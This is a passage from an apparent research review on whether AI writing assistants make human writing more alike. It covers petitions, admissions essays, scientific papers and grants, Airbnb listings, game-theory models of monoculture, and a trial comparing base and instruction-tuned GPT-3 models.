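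Individual petitions used a richer vocabulary. The share of distinct words in a typical 50-word stretch rose by 0.049 from about 0.80, and the reading level rose by one and a half school grades. But many writers now used the same vocabulary. Before the tool, the most common verbs in petition titles were short ones such as "stop" and "let". Afterwards, the share of titles using "implement" rose from under 1% to 4 or 5%. Its use jumped in October in the three countries with the tool and around December in Australia, which suggests that this tool, rather than chatbots in general, caused the change. American spelling and vocabulary also became more common in British, Canadian and Australian petitions.

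Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions on five-point scales. Average writing quality rose from 2.73 before the tool to 3.43 after it, and persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12. These ratings have no Australian comparison, so other assistants may account for some of the gain. Support from the site's readers did not increase. The share of petitions with at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The share with ten signatures fell by 5.3 points, but whether this is statistically significant depends on how the analysis groups its errors.

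### How much of the rise the tool explains

Corpus and colleagues couldn't see who used the tool, so they measured the effect of having access to it. They also trained a detector on drafts from the tool. In the last of the eleven weeks, it flagged 67.9% of petitions in the countries with access and 27.7% in Australia, where people could still use other assistants. It also flagged 8.8% in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so some of its flags are false alarms. Many people with access therefore wrote without the tool, and many Australians had AI help, so the effect of use is presumably larger than 0.056.

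If the flags are accurate, both petitions in a random pair were AI-written about 46% of the time in the countries with the tool and 8% of the time in Australia. As a rough estimate, if only those pairs became more alike, each would need to gain about 0.15 in similarity to raise the overall average similarity by 0.056.

Relying on one comparison country is riskier. A wave of petitions about a single cause makes petitions more similar whatever tools people write with, as a viral campaign against an oil-drilling project may have done in March 2023. The war in Gaza began five days after the launch and could have produced a false effect if it prompted proportionally more petitions in Britain and North America than in Australia. However, the mix of topics across 13 categories hardly changed after the launch. The rise in similarity also stayed about the same size throughout the eleven weeks, whereas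 petitions about a news event tend to come and go.

The mix of topics stayed stable, so the petitions probably converged more in how people argued for their causes than in which causes they chose. The thirteen topic categories are too coarse to settle this, since petitions about schools, for example, could have converged on a few standard demands.

Corpus and colleagues registered their main analysis in advance but added the similarity analysis later, which gave them more freedom to pick a measure that happened to work. This is a modest concern, because mean pairwise similarity is the usual choice and the estimate is almost 18 standard errors from zero. With only four countries, the standard errors are uncertain. Grouping them by country instead of by month widened the interval for extra words from 47–60 to 39–68. A similar widening would still leave the effect on similarity well above zero.

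The extra length, which Liu and Shu warned about, is the more serious alternative explanation for the rise in similarity. Petitions about government and politics could be used to check it, because the tool changed their vocabulary and reading level but had no significant effect on their length. If similarity rose among these petitions, length would be an unlikely cause, but Corpus and colleagues tested only style and outcomes in this group, not similarity.

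The estimate may not apply to general chatbots. Everyone on Change.org used the same model with the same hidden instructions, typed a short description and received a complete draft. People who open ChatGPT or a competitor choose their own wording and can argue with the answer, which should allow more variety. It is uncertain how many do so, since most people in Anderson and colleagues' trial pasted in the task. The 0.056 figure may also understate AI's whole effect, because it excludes any convergence that other assistants had already caused in all four countries. Built-in tools are also a common way to use an assistant. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could start a petition only through the tool.

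### Writing style before and after ChatGPT

Most field studies have no equivalent of Australia and must rely on the date of ChatGPT's launch. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) used that date to study how much people's writing styles vary. Its analyses cover more than 880,000 texts in total. Its headline figure, a 21 to 50% fall in the variance of writing complexity, comes from tests in which models rewrote old texts, not from changes in what people published.

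"Writing complexity" here is an average of five scores. Four measure vocabulary, such as the share of distinct words and the number of words that occur only once, and the fifth measures the typical distance between grammatically linked words in a sentence. The variance is higher when the texts in a collection differ more in how plain or elaborate they are.

For the before-and-after analysis, Sourati and colleagues calculated this variance for every month from January 2018, using stories from a Reddit writing forum, local news from the site Patch, and abstracts of computer-science preprints. They then fitted

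$$\text{variance}_m = a + b\,\text{Time}_m + c\,\text{Onset}_m + d\,\text{Post}_m$$

where $b$ is the trend before ChatGPT, $c$ is any sudden jump at its launch, and $d$ is the change in the trend afterwards. Separately, they estimated the share of AI-written texts with a detector and asked whether its past values helped to predict the variance, beyond what the variance's own history could predict. This is a Granger test.

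| Source | Texts | Jump at launch | Trend after launch | Does past AI use predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | 318,490 | None detected | Turned further downward | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Patch news | 379,583 | Fall | Turned downward (p = 0.049) | Not detectably (p = 0.114) |
| Preprint abstracts | 80,238 | None detected | Existing decline became steeper | Yes (p = 0.036) |

The trend turned downward, or further downward, in all three sources: local news, Reddit and abstracts. This consistency is the best evidence in this part of the work. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, and the paper itself both mention a sharp drop in variability when ChatGPT appeared, but only the local news shows one. Local news is also the only source in which AI use did not predict the variance. The Reddit result comes from a model with about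 41 coefficients and only about 62 usable months of data, so it could easily reflect noise. Among the abstracts, variance had been falling since well before ChatGPT, although the decline became nearly three times as steep.

A Granger test also can't establish a cause. If a forum gained many new members who wrote alike and happened to use chatbots, AI use could predict falling variance without causing it.

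The rewriting tests avoid this problem by holding the writers fixed. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them under neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They give detailed results for two instructions, giving 12 combinations of model, instruction and source. The variance fell significantly in ten of these. It fell most, by about 50%, when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, the variance rose by 23%, just short of statistical significance. So rewriting usually narrows the range of styles, but how much depends heavily on the model and the request.

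The rewriting seems to have changed little of the content. In 87% of cases, the original and rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95. Tacheny found that such scores have no fixed meaning, but four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs manually and rated their similarity of content 2.97 out of 3. The sample was very small and the raters were not independent, though the result is what one would expect from a request to rephrase.

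The work is therefore evidence about style much more than about ideas. In the rewriting tests, the writer has already had the idea before the model sees the text, so the tests could hardly detect a loss of ideas. The before-and-after analysis measures variation in style, such as how rich the vocabulary is, so it could count a thousand stories with different plots as homogeneous, or a thousand versions of one plot as diverse. In Doshi and Hauser's trial, by contrast, writers could see the model's ideas but had to write every sentence themselves.

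Style still carries information about people. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from their writing, then applied them to rewritten versions of the same texts. For the age group of members of the US Congress, the accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. After rewriting, the classifiers also labelled authors as older, male and Democratic more often. Writers who use the same models may therefore converge on a particular voice as well as losing some of their own.

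### Airbnb listings

Rental hosts have a practical reason to make their listings stand out, which makes listings a useful contrast with petitions and stories. *Platform Content Convergence?* (Schaschek, 2025) compared Airbnb descriptions from before and after ChatGPT's introduction. Average pairwise similarity differed significantly between the two sets, but the abstract doesn't give the size or direction of the difference.

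Even a clear rise in similarity would be hard to attribute to ChatGPT. All hosts gained access to it at about the same time, so the comparison is between periods rather than between hosts with and without access. Similarity could rise without AI if more professional managers joined or hosts learned which phrases attract bookings. Listings also describe real flats, so when two hosts both advertise a "cosy retreat", their wording is less varied but their flats are as different as before.

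### Research papers and grant proposals

Scientific writing has longer records, which show why the date of ChatGPT's launch is a poor substitute for a comparison group. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) sampled more than 26,000 papers from eight fields, published between 2015 and 2025. They compared each paper with a fixed number of papers from the preceding five years, so growth in the literature could not by itself produce more matches. They also compared passages of equal length, which largely avoids the problem with length. A match required high embedding similarity and at least six shared technical terms, but no identical run of five words and no shared author.

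In papers from 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.43% of the text matched earlier work. In 2025 papers, the average was 1.34%, and a quarter of them had at least one matching passage. The share roughly tripled but is still small, and the rise began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release could have affected published papers. Doron-Arad and Mossel think assistants may have accelerated an older trend, as may shared disciplinary conventions and electronic access that draws researchers to the same papers.

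Their analysis includes a measure of ideas, which is unusual for field data. They had a language model pick out matches that express essentially the same scientific proposition, and it found 155 pairs in the six years to 2020 and 139 in 2025 alone. They ran this test only after finding the main result, and a shared proposition in one passage doesn't mean that two papers make the same contribution. Still, the increase makes a purely stylistic explanation less likely. Both measures cover only resemblance to earlier papers, and resemblance among papers written at the same time could change differently.

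*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers, and measures the share of distinct four-word phrases that occur in at least two papers. That share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026, when the use of assistants should have been at its highest. The rise began three conferences before any author could have used ChatGPT. The measure is also fragile, since the most widely shared phrases for 2020 initially came from a copyright notice in most of the sampled papers. It detects only exact repetition, so it would miss papers that make the same points in different words.

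Comparing heavier and lighter users isolates the effect of assistants better than comparing writing from different years. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that researchers who adopted GPT, both junior and senior, moved markedly towards its style after ChatGPT's release, while non-adopters' writing stayed more stable. A general change in academic style would have moved both groups. But researchers choose whether to adopt GPT, and those who do may differ from the rest in other ways.

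One such difference is the field they work in. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that, after ChatGPT's release, computer-science abstracts that closely resembled another abstract showed more signs of AI use. Assistants might make abstracts alike, or people in crowded fields, where abstracts are already alike, might use assistants more. If crowding were the explanation, heavy users' abstracts should also be unusually similar to papers from 2022. They were not, though they were more similar to other papers from 2023. This is tentative evidence that assistants make abstracts more alike.

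The best evidence on research comes from comparing people with themselves. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), two major US funders of research. Their data covered all public awards from 2021 to 2025 and confidential proposals, including rejected ones, from two universities. For each abstract from 2023 onwards, they used its vocabulary to estimate the share of sentences modified by AI. They also measured the abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before.

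Abstracts with more AI involvement were closer to recently funded work than other abstracts by the same investigator. Compared with abstracts at the 25th percentile of AI involvement, those at the 75th were about 5 percentile points less distinctive for NSF awards and about 4 points less distinctive for NIH awards. More AI involvement was also associated with lower distinctiveness in the confidential proposals, so a reviewer preference for conventional projects does not fully explain the pattern.

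To see whether polished wording explained the result, Qian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021 and measured their distinctiveness again. It hardly changed, which suggests that the proposed projects themselves had moved closer to the mainstream. But the 2021 abstracts were presumably compared with earlier awards, written before assistants were common. By 2024 or 2025, much of the recently funded work contained AI-styled text, so a proposal in that style might look closer to it because of its style alone. Rewriting recent abstracts that show no sign of AI use would be a better check.

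Comparing proposals by the same investigator controls for lasting differences in talent, taste and field, but not for differences between that person's projects. A researcher might write a risky proposal alone and use an AI assistant for a routine one. The routine proposal would then be less distinctive and more AI-written, even though the assistant hadn't changed the idea. Qian and colleagues therefore present their results as associations rather than causal effects.

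### Why preference tuning stays hidden in field data

Sourati and colleagues suggest that two stages of training narrow a model's language. The model first learns to predict likely text, which favours common patterns, and alignment then rewards whatever a limited group of annotators prefers. Their data can't separate the effects of these stages, because they did not compare any model before and after alignment. Studies that rely on ChatGPT's launch and the randomised trials have the same limitation, since they only measure the effects of an assistant that has already been through both stages.

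Change.org's tool combines a model, a hidden prompt and an interface that offers a complete draft, and any of these could make petitions alike. When the company briefly switched to a different model in mid-2024, petitions became noticeably shorter. A model's habits can evidently pass into what thousands of people publish, but we can't tell from the switch which part of training produced them. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers would need to give similar writers the same tool, running versions of one model from before and after that stage. No platform in these studies did so, and a company would have little reason to offer its users the less finished version.

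## Adoption, incentives and the cost of lost variety

Anyone who writes a petition with Change.org's tool gets a more polished text. If the text also resembles thousands of others, it mostly harms other people, such as readers who keep seeing the same phrases and petitioners whose causes no longer stand out. This could be a social dilemma, in which each person does what benefits them and everyone ends up worse off than if all had held back. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) describes creative variety as a public good. Each distinctive work adds to a pool that everyone can draw on, and people deplete the pool when they attend only to the quality of their own work.

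Whether it is a true dilemma depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss. Suppose $n$ people do the same task. Each gains $g$ by using the assistant, and each user makes the pool worth $c$ less to every one of the $n$ people. Using the assistant then pays for the individual but harms the group if

$$c < g < nc$$

In an example with invented figures, each of 1,000 writers gains 5 by using the assistant, but every writer loses 0.02 in variety for each person who uses it. Each user's choice leaves that user 4.98 ahead, while the group loses 20 in total. When all 1,000 use the assistant, each gains 5 and loses 20. If the gain were 25 instead, the loss of variety would be just as large, but the gain would outweigh it.

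Readers and buyers can correct the dilemma by rewarding work less when it resembles what they have already seen, because the writer's own gain then shrinks as adoption rises. To do this, they must see enough of the works together to notice the resemblance, and they must mind it. A teacher marking thirty essays on one question may well notice, but someone signing a single petition won't. Writers must also find out in time to change course. Mikeda argues that they seldom ask whether another person would have got the same result, since their draft looks good and no interface shows them what other users received. Mikeda offers no new data for this mechanism, but it fits the brainstorming trial by Anderson and colleagues, where each person's own list stayed as varied as before.

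Success can also spread the habits that reduce variety the most. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulated a population in which some people took suggestions from AI but did most of the work themselves, while others left most of it to AI. When selection acted on individuals, those who left most of the work to AI prevailed, even though they reduced cultural variance more.

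### How variety changes with the adoption rate

Most of the randomised trials compared full access to an assistant with none, but in real populations some people use an assistant and others don't. Nguyen and colleagues handle this mixed case with a formula based on drawing two works at random from a large population in which a share $x$ of people use the assistant.

| The two works | Probability | Average difference |
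|---|---|---|
| Both unaided | $(1-x)^2$ | $D_{HH}$ |
| Both assisted | $x^2$ | $D_{AA}$ |
| One of each | $2x(1-x)$ | $D_{HA}$ |

The 2 in the last row is there because either work may be the assisted one. Collective diversity is the average difference over all such draws:

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{HH} + x^2 D_{AA} + 2x(1-x) D_{HA}$$

This example uses invented diversity values of 0.60 for two unaided works, 0.30 for two assisted works and 0.58 for one of each. At 25% adoption, diversity is 0.5625 × 0.60 + 0.0625 × 0.30 + 0.375 × 0.58 = 0.574. The last column below shows the same calculation with $D_{HA}$ raised from 0.58 to 0.70.

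| Adoption rate | Diversity if $D_{HA}$ = 0.58 | Diversity if $D_{HA}$ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.25 | 0.574 | 0.619 |
| 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.575 |
| 0.75 | 0.424 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

In the middle column, variety falls by 0.026 when the first quarter of the population adopts and by 0.124 when the last quarter does. A society could therefore see little change early in adoption and still be on course to lose half its original variety. This acceleration isn't specific to the chosen numbers. With embedding similarity, $D_{HA}$ can never be lower than the average of $D_{HH}$ and $D_{AA}$, so the curve never bends upwards.

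Diversity can nevertheless rise at first, as in the last column. Rearranging the formula shows when:

$$D(x) = D_{HH} + 2x(D_{HA} - D_{HH}) - x^2(2D_{HA} - D_{HH} - D_{AA})$$

When $x$ is small, $x^2$ is negligible, so whether diversity rises or falls depends on the sign of $D_{HA} - D_{HH}$. Diversity rises if an assisted work differs more from a typical unaided work than two unaided works differ from each other. Assisted works resemble one another, but while they are rare, a random pair seldom contains two of them. With $D_{HA}$ at 0.70, diversity peaks at 0.62 when 20% of people use the assistant and is back at 0.60 by 40%. Nguyen and colleagues found several such peaks at partial adoption when they gave users a more varied assistant.

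Average quality, by contrast, rises linearly with adoption, because each new user adds the same gain. The dilemma can therefore appear partway through adoption. Suppose full adoption raises average quality by 0.20, a point of quality is worth as much as a point of diversity, and $D_{HA}$ is 0.58. The total benefit is greatest at about 31% adoption and falls to zero by 62%. At full adoption, people are 0.10 worse off than with no assistant. Yet at every stage the next person gains by adopting, since one more user barely changes the diversity of a large population.

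Real adoption may not follow the formula exactly. Nguyen and colleagues mixed works collected under separate conditions, so nobody in their study chose whether to use an assistant. If people with conventional ideas adopt first, the remaining unaided works will be more varied than the original set. If unaided writers read a lot of assisted work and pick up its habits, $D_{HH}$ itself will fall.

### Monoculture and competition

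Sharing a tool can do harm even when nobody values variety for its own sake. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can either rank the candidates itself, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

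Suppose the true order is A, B, C, but the algorithm places C above B. If both firms follow it, they hire A and C. If one firm makes its own ranking and happens to put B first, the two hire A and B.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will use whatever its rival does, even though the hires would be better on average if both firms ranked for themselves. The proof has two conditions:

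- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate at the top of either list is better on average than the one in second place on that list.
- A firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a poorer judge leaves better candidates behind.

The result follows from a case in which the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well by using it or by making its own ranking. A firm that makes its own ranking does better when its rival also makes its own, because that rival leaves better candidates than one using the algorithm. Two firms that both use the algorithm would therefore both gain if they both gave it up. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but both would still be better off if neither did.

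The theorem shows that such algorithms exist, not that most algorithms are like this. An accurate enough algorithm improves hiring even when everybody uses it. Where a loss does occur, it may be tolerable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk there.

Two firms can't hire the same person, but two writers can publish much the same story. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, therefore modelled users of an AI tool who earn less when they produce similar content. Each user produces one of many kinds of content. Kind $k$ is worth $d_k$ to someone who is alone in producing it, and if $C_k$ users produce it, each earns

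$$\frac{d_k}{C_k^{\gamma}}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly similarity is penalized. When $\gamma$ is 0 there is no penalty, when it is 1 the users split the value equally, and when it is very large only unique work earns anything.

Raghavan's model assumes that all users want the same thing from the tool. They can adjust their prompts and settings to make its output more or less varied, but they cannot change how its possible answers rank by likelihood. Raghavan calls this assumption stylised, and detailed prompts can change the ranking. Without some such limit, though, users of one tool could get entirely different answers, and there would be no homogenisation in the model to study.

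Raghavan proved that users produce more varied content when more of them compete and when the penalty for similarity is heavier. They still produce less variety than would maximize total benefit. His simplest example has two users and two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2, and users who choose the same kind split its value equally. If the other user picks the first kind with probability $p$, that kind is worth $3(1-p) + 1.5p$ and the second is worth $2p + (1-p)$. These are equal at $p = 0.8$, so when both users pick the first kind with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy.

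| What both users do | Chance of picking the first kind | Chance that the two works differ | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore competition | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Maximise their own earnings | 0.8 | 0.32 | 3.60 |
| Follow the best common strategy | 0.6 | 0.48 | 3.80 |

Competition recovers only three quarters of the possible improvement here, because a user who switches from the first kind to the second leaves more of the first for the rival but has no reason to count the rival's gain. Raghavan showed that selfish behaviour always yields at least half of the greatest possible welfare.

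Competition can also change which AI tool is best. Raghavan had six small open models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S and lose out if someone else gives the same answer. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 68%. With enough rivals, Phi-3.5 did better than Llama because it could produce a wider range of valid answers. Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive post-training might explain the difference, but he did not test the base models.

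None of this helps where similarity doesn't hurt the user. In Raghavan's example, teachers who generate homework with AI have no reason to avoid identical problem sets until somebody publishes the solutions. In the model, users also have a good sense of what their rivals will produce, which Mikeda thinks real users lack.

### An experiment with rewards for originality

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether real users produce more varied work when they are paid for originality. They ran two preregistered trials. In one, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In each trial, a randomly chosen half got a chat assistant based on GPT-5 mini, which they had to prompt at least once but could otherwise use as they liked. Independently of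 who got the assistant, the researchers told half of the participants that bonuses would go to the most original entries and the other half that bonuses would depend on technical quality. Any number of people could earn a bonus.

The results below use one widely used embedding model. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Stories | Product pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in similarity with AI when quality paid | 0.062 | 0.117 |
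| Rise in similarity with AI when originality paid | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| Share of the rise offset by paying for originality | 30% (±85 points) | 74% (±35 points) |

The effect of rewarding originality is convincing for the pitches. Among people with AI, those offered the reward wrote significantly more varied pitches on six of the seven embedding measures. The story trial was half the size, and its interval is wide enough that the reward might have had no effect or removed the whole effect of AI. Pitches written with AI still remained somewhat more alike than those written without it on most measures.

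The offset for pitches was 66 to 79% under four general-purpose embedding models, but only 8% and 28% under two models built to capture style. Rewarding originality may therefore do more to vary what people say than how they say it, though the intervals for the style figures are very wide.

People rewarded for originality kept using the assistant but copied less from it. In the median pitch, 67% of three-word phrases came from the AI when originality was rewarded, compared with 87% when quality was rewarded. Better prompting seems to have contributed little, since people rewarded for originality in the story trial spent up to 50% more time writing prompts without a matching gain in variety. Participants who copied more had used AI for writing more often, which suggests that practice alone won't teach people to avoid sounding alike.

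Greater originality came with modestly lower technical quality, as scored by a language model. The lower quality doesn't explain the extra variety among pitches, because that variety remained when Jo and Raghavan compared only pitches with the same score.

The experiment shows that people can diversify when someone asks them to and promises to pay for it, but it does not isolate the effect of the payment. Participants in the originality group also read that they were competing with thousands of others and should find their own voice, and either message could have changed how they wrote. Buyers in real markets seldom say so clearly that they want something different.

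College applicants have more reason than most writers to be distinctive, since they compete for scarce places and the same officers read many essays. Yet *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, which covers 372,793 essays from four American universities, reports that essays after ChatGPT's release had a more varied vocabulary but less varied ideas and less distinctive themes. A controlled experiment reproduced the pattern. The richer vocabulary made essays seem more creative, which outweighed the effect of their more conventional content. Readers who respond to vocabulary this way would reward essays even as their ideas became more alike.

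*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found that most applicants to one institution in the 2025 cycle submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the rules forbade it. The institution admitted them less often than comparable applicants who hadn't used AI. In an experiment, admissions officers often recognised AI writing and gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-generated. If AI use caused the lower admission rate, these applicants were not in a social dilemma, because they were harming their own chances. The penalty is also a poor way to discourage homogenisation, because it applies to essays that look AI-written, and a conventional essay that passes as human escapes it.

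### What lost variety costs

How much the lost variety matters depends on what people need it for. A company looking for one good product idea may lose little. If it collects 100 independent ideas whose quality follows a bell curve, the best lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 50 lies 2.25 above it, so losing half of the distinct ideas lowers the expected quality of the best one by about 0.26 standard deviations. Holzner and colleagues' pooled estimate of the individual gain, 0.27, would just offset that loss, and the larger pooled estimate of 0.54 would offset the loss of three quarters of the ideas. But this assumes that the assistant improves the best ideas as much as the average ones, and in Doshi and Hauser's trial the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

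Variety matters more when people build on one another's ideas. Twenty distinct ideas can form 190 pairs, but ten can form only 45, so halving the number of ideas removes about three quarters of the possible pairs. Most combinations are worthless, but nobody knows in advance which ones are valuable. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) stress this kind of loss in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They cite research in which breakthroughs often came from recombining ideas across fields, and in which groups of people who reasoned differently solved problems better than groups of the most able individuals.

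They also argue that rare expressions, unusual ways of reasoning and culturally specific voices are the most likely to disappear. Some of these carry practical information. For example, people at risk of Alzheimer's disease may start to leave out small words such as "the" and "are", and an assistant that puts those words back could remove an early warning sign.

Sourati and colleagues accept that standardisation has benefits, though they consider the risks substantial. Too much variety makes it harder to communicate and coordinate. A common standard can reduce prejudice against speakers of nonstandard dialects, and removing personal markers from a text makes its author harder to profile. Sameness is mostly an advantage in a safety notice or a contract, and higher average quality helps every reader. The article is an opinion piece, and its evidence that texts converge is much more direct than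 its evidence that societies think less well as a result.

Some of the harm may come later. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of what happens when developers train new models on the output of old ones, which can make the new models less varied and less accurate. Using AI then benefits each person today but makes future models worse for everybody. In the analysis, AI eventually lowers welfare for the most important types of tasks.

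de Rooij and Biskjaer read the evidence less gloomily. They interpret the small homogenising effect in their meta-analysis as a gradual reorganisation of creative diversity, which depends on the task, the way people work with AI and the scale of use, and not as a loss of creativity. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) goes further in its subtitle, "How AI Reduces Diversity but Increases Novelty". This is possible in principle. If AI puts specialist knowledge into a common form, a biologist may find it easier to borrow from an economist, and new combinations could appear even while papers within each field grow more alike.

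If variety is moving, it should turn up elsewhere, for example between fields or between communities that use AI differently. The trials can't detect this, because they measure variety among people doing the same task. De Rooij and Biskjaer also report signs that homogenisation may persist after people stop working with AI and extend to real-world settings. Those signs are compatible with a reorganisation of variety, but they aren't evidence of new variety replacing what the original tasks lost.

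## An experiment comparing tuned and untuned writing assistants

Padmakumar and He ran what appears to be the only trial that gave people a base model as well as a post-trained one and measured how similar their writing became, so it tests the training link and the user link together. Between March and July 2023, they used Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to hire 38 people in the United States, all native English speakers with writing or copyediting experience.

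In each session, a participant wrote three argumentative essays of about 300 words, each on a different question from a *New York Times* series for students, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. The participant wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (OpenAI's base model davinci), and one with InstructGPT (text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback), in random order. Each participant completed one to three sessions. This gave 100 essays in each condition, ten on each of ten questions.

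Both models suggested ways to continue a writer's draft, rather than chatting. When the writer pressed the Tab key, a menu offered five continuations, each at most 30 tokens (short words or pieces of words) long. The writer could insert one, edit it or ignore them all, but had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay. Padmakumar and He set both models to favour variety, with a temperature of 0.9, at which a model picks less likely words fairly often, and penalties of 0.5 for repeating words. The software logged every keystroke, so the researchers knew whether each character came from the person or the model.

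| Average per essay | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions | 9.62 | 9.15 |
| Acceptance rate | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Share of characters from the model | 35.6% | 32.5% |

People used the two models almost equally. If they had mostly ignored GPT-3, their essays would have stayed varied regardless of how varied its suggestions were.

### How much variety the essays lost

Padmakumar and He compared essays on the same question, both in full and after a language model had reduced them to key points.

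| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points, by wording | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Similarity of key points, by embeddings | 0.6305 | 0.6284 | 0.6437 |
| Similarity of full essays, by wording | 0.1498 | 0.1523 | 0.1621 |
| Similarity of full essays, by embeddings | 0.6044 | 0.6130 | 0.6318 |
| Share of unique key points, strict cut-off | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.950 |
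| Share of unique key points, looser cut-off | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.877 |

On every row, the InstructGPT essays were significantly less varied than both other sets, but the difference was small. Measured by wording, their key points were 8% more similar to each other than those of people writing alone. A hundred essays contained about 690 key points, so at the looser cut-off for uniqueness, the InstructGPT essays had roughly 44 fewer distinct points than the unaided ones, and the GPT-3 essays about 10 fewer.

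Part of the similarity came from essays repeating the question. "Selfish to pursue risky sports" appeared 11 times in the InstructGPT essays and comes almost word for word from one of the ten prompts. The most common phrases in essays people wrote alone were more often generic, like "but on the other hand". Two essays that repeat the question score as more similar in wording even if they answer it differently. This should affect the embedding scores less, and they also rose.

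None of the differences between writing with GPT-3 and writing alone was significant, but a base model may still have an effect. GPT-3's estimated effect on similarity ranges from slightly negative to about a third of InstructGPT's, depending on the row. Even with 100 independent scores per arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed a small effect. The direct comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT is more informative, and that difference was significant.

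The trial found no improvement in individual essays to offset the loss of diversity. Padmakumar and He rated ten essays from each group, and the average score for depth of discussion was 3.95 for unaided essays, 3.85 with GPT-3 and 3.80 with InstructGPT. Scores for grammar and relevance were similarly close. Their conference slides, *Does Writing With Language Models (LLMs) Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), present sameness as a trade-off for the better performance that tuning brings. That better performance appears in benchmarks of the models but not in these essays, though ten essays per group are too few to reveal a modest gain.

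### Inserted text and the writers' own text

InstructGPT could have made the essays more alike by inserting similar text into many of them, or by leading people to write more like one another. The keystroke record suggests that the inserted text was responsible. The five-word phrases that people typed themselves were distributed similarly in all three conditions, while the text InstructGPT contributed repeated common phrases more often.

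To compare ideas, Padmakumar and He matched each key point to the closest sentence in the essay and attributed the point to the model if the model had written more than half of that sentence's characters. In the median essay, about 40% of the key points came from the model, whether it was GPT-3 or InstructGPT. The points from InstructGPT were more similar to one another than those from GPT-3, while the points people wrote themselves were equally similar with either model.

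So most of the loss of diversity probably came from the inserted text. It is less certain that people's own thinking stayed as varied, because the comparison of their own key points covers only the two groups that wrote with a model. Padmakumar and He explain that the points a person adds to a co-written essay are only some of those the person would have made alone, so they can't be compared with the points in essays written without help. If both models narrowed people's thinking equally, this test would miss it. It would also miss cases where a writer liked a suggestion but rejected it and typed the same idea in other words, because the idea would be recorded as the writer's own.

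This kind of anchoring can happen. In Doshi and Hauser's trial, writers couldn't paste GPT-4's ideas, but their stories still moved closer to them. The tools may explain the difference. A complete plot read before writing can shape a whole story, but a few words suggested in the middle of an argument give the writer less to borrow beyond the words themselves.

Other trials also link the loss of diversity to how much the AI writes. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that argumentative essays on the same topic were significantly less varied when the AI was the main writer than when a person was, with or without AI help. In Jo and Raghavan's pitch trial, greater variety was also associated with less copying. In Padmakumar and He's InstructGPT essays, however, the share of model text correlated only weakly with similarity to other essays,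 which is only weak support for the idea that inserted text causes the loss.

InstructGPT's suggestions were also less varied within a menu, on average. The five options had an average similarity of 0.20 with InstructGPT and 0.11 with GPT-3. But collective diversity depends on whether different writers get similar suggestions, which this comparison doesn't measure. A model could offer every writer the same five very different ideas and still make their essays alike.

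### What else separated the two models

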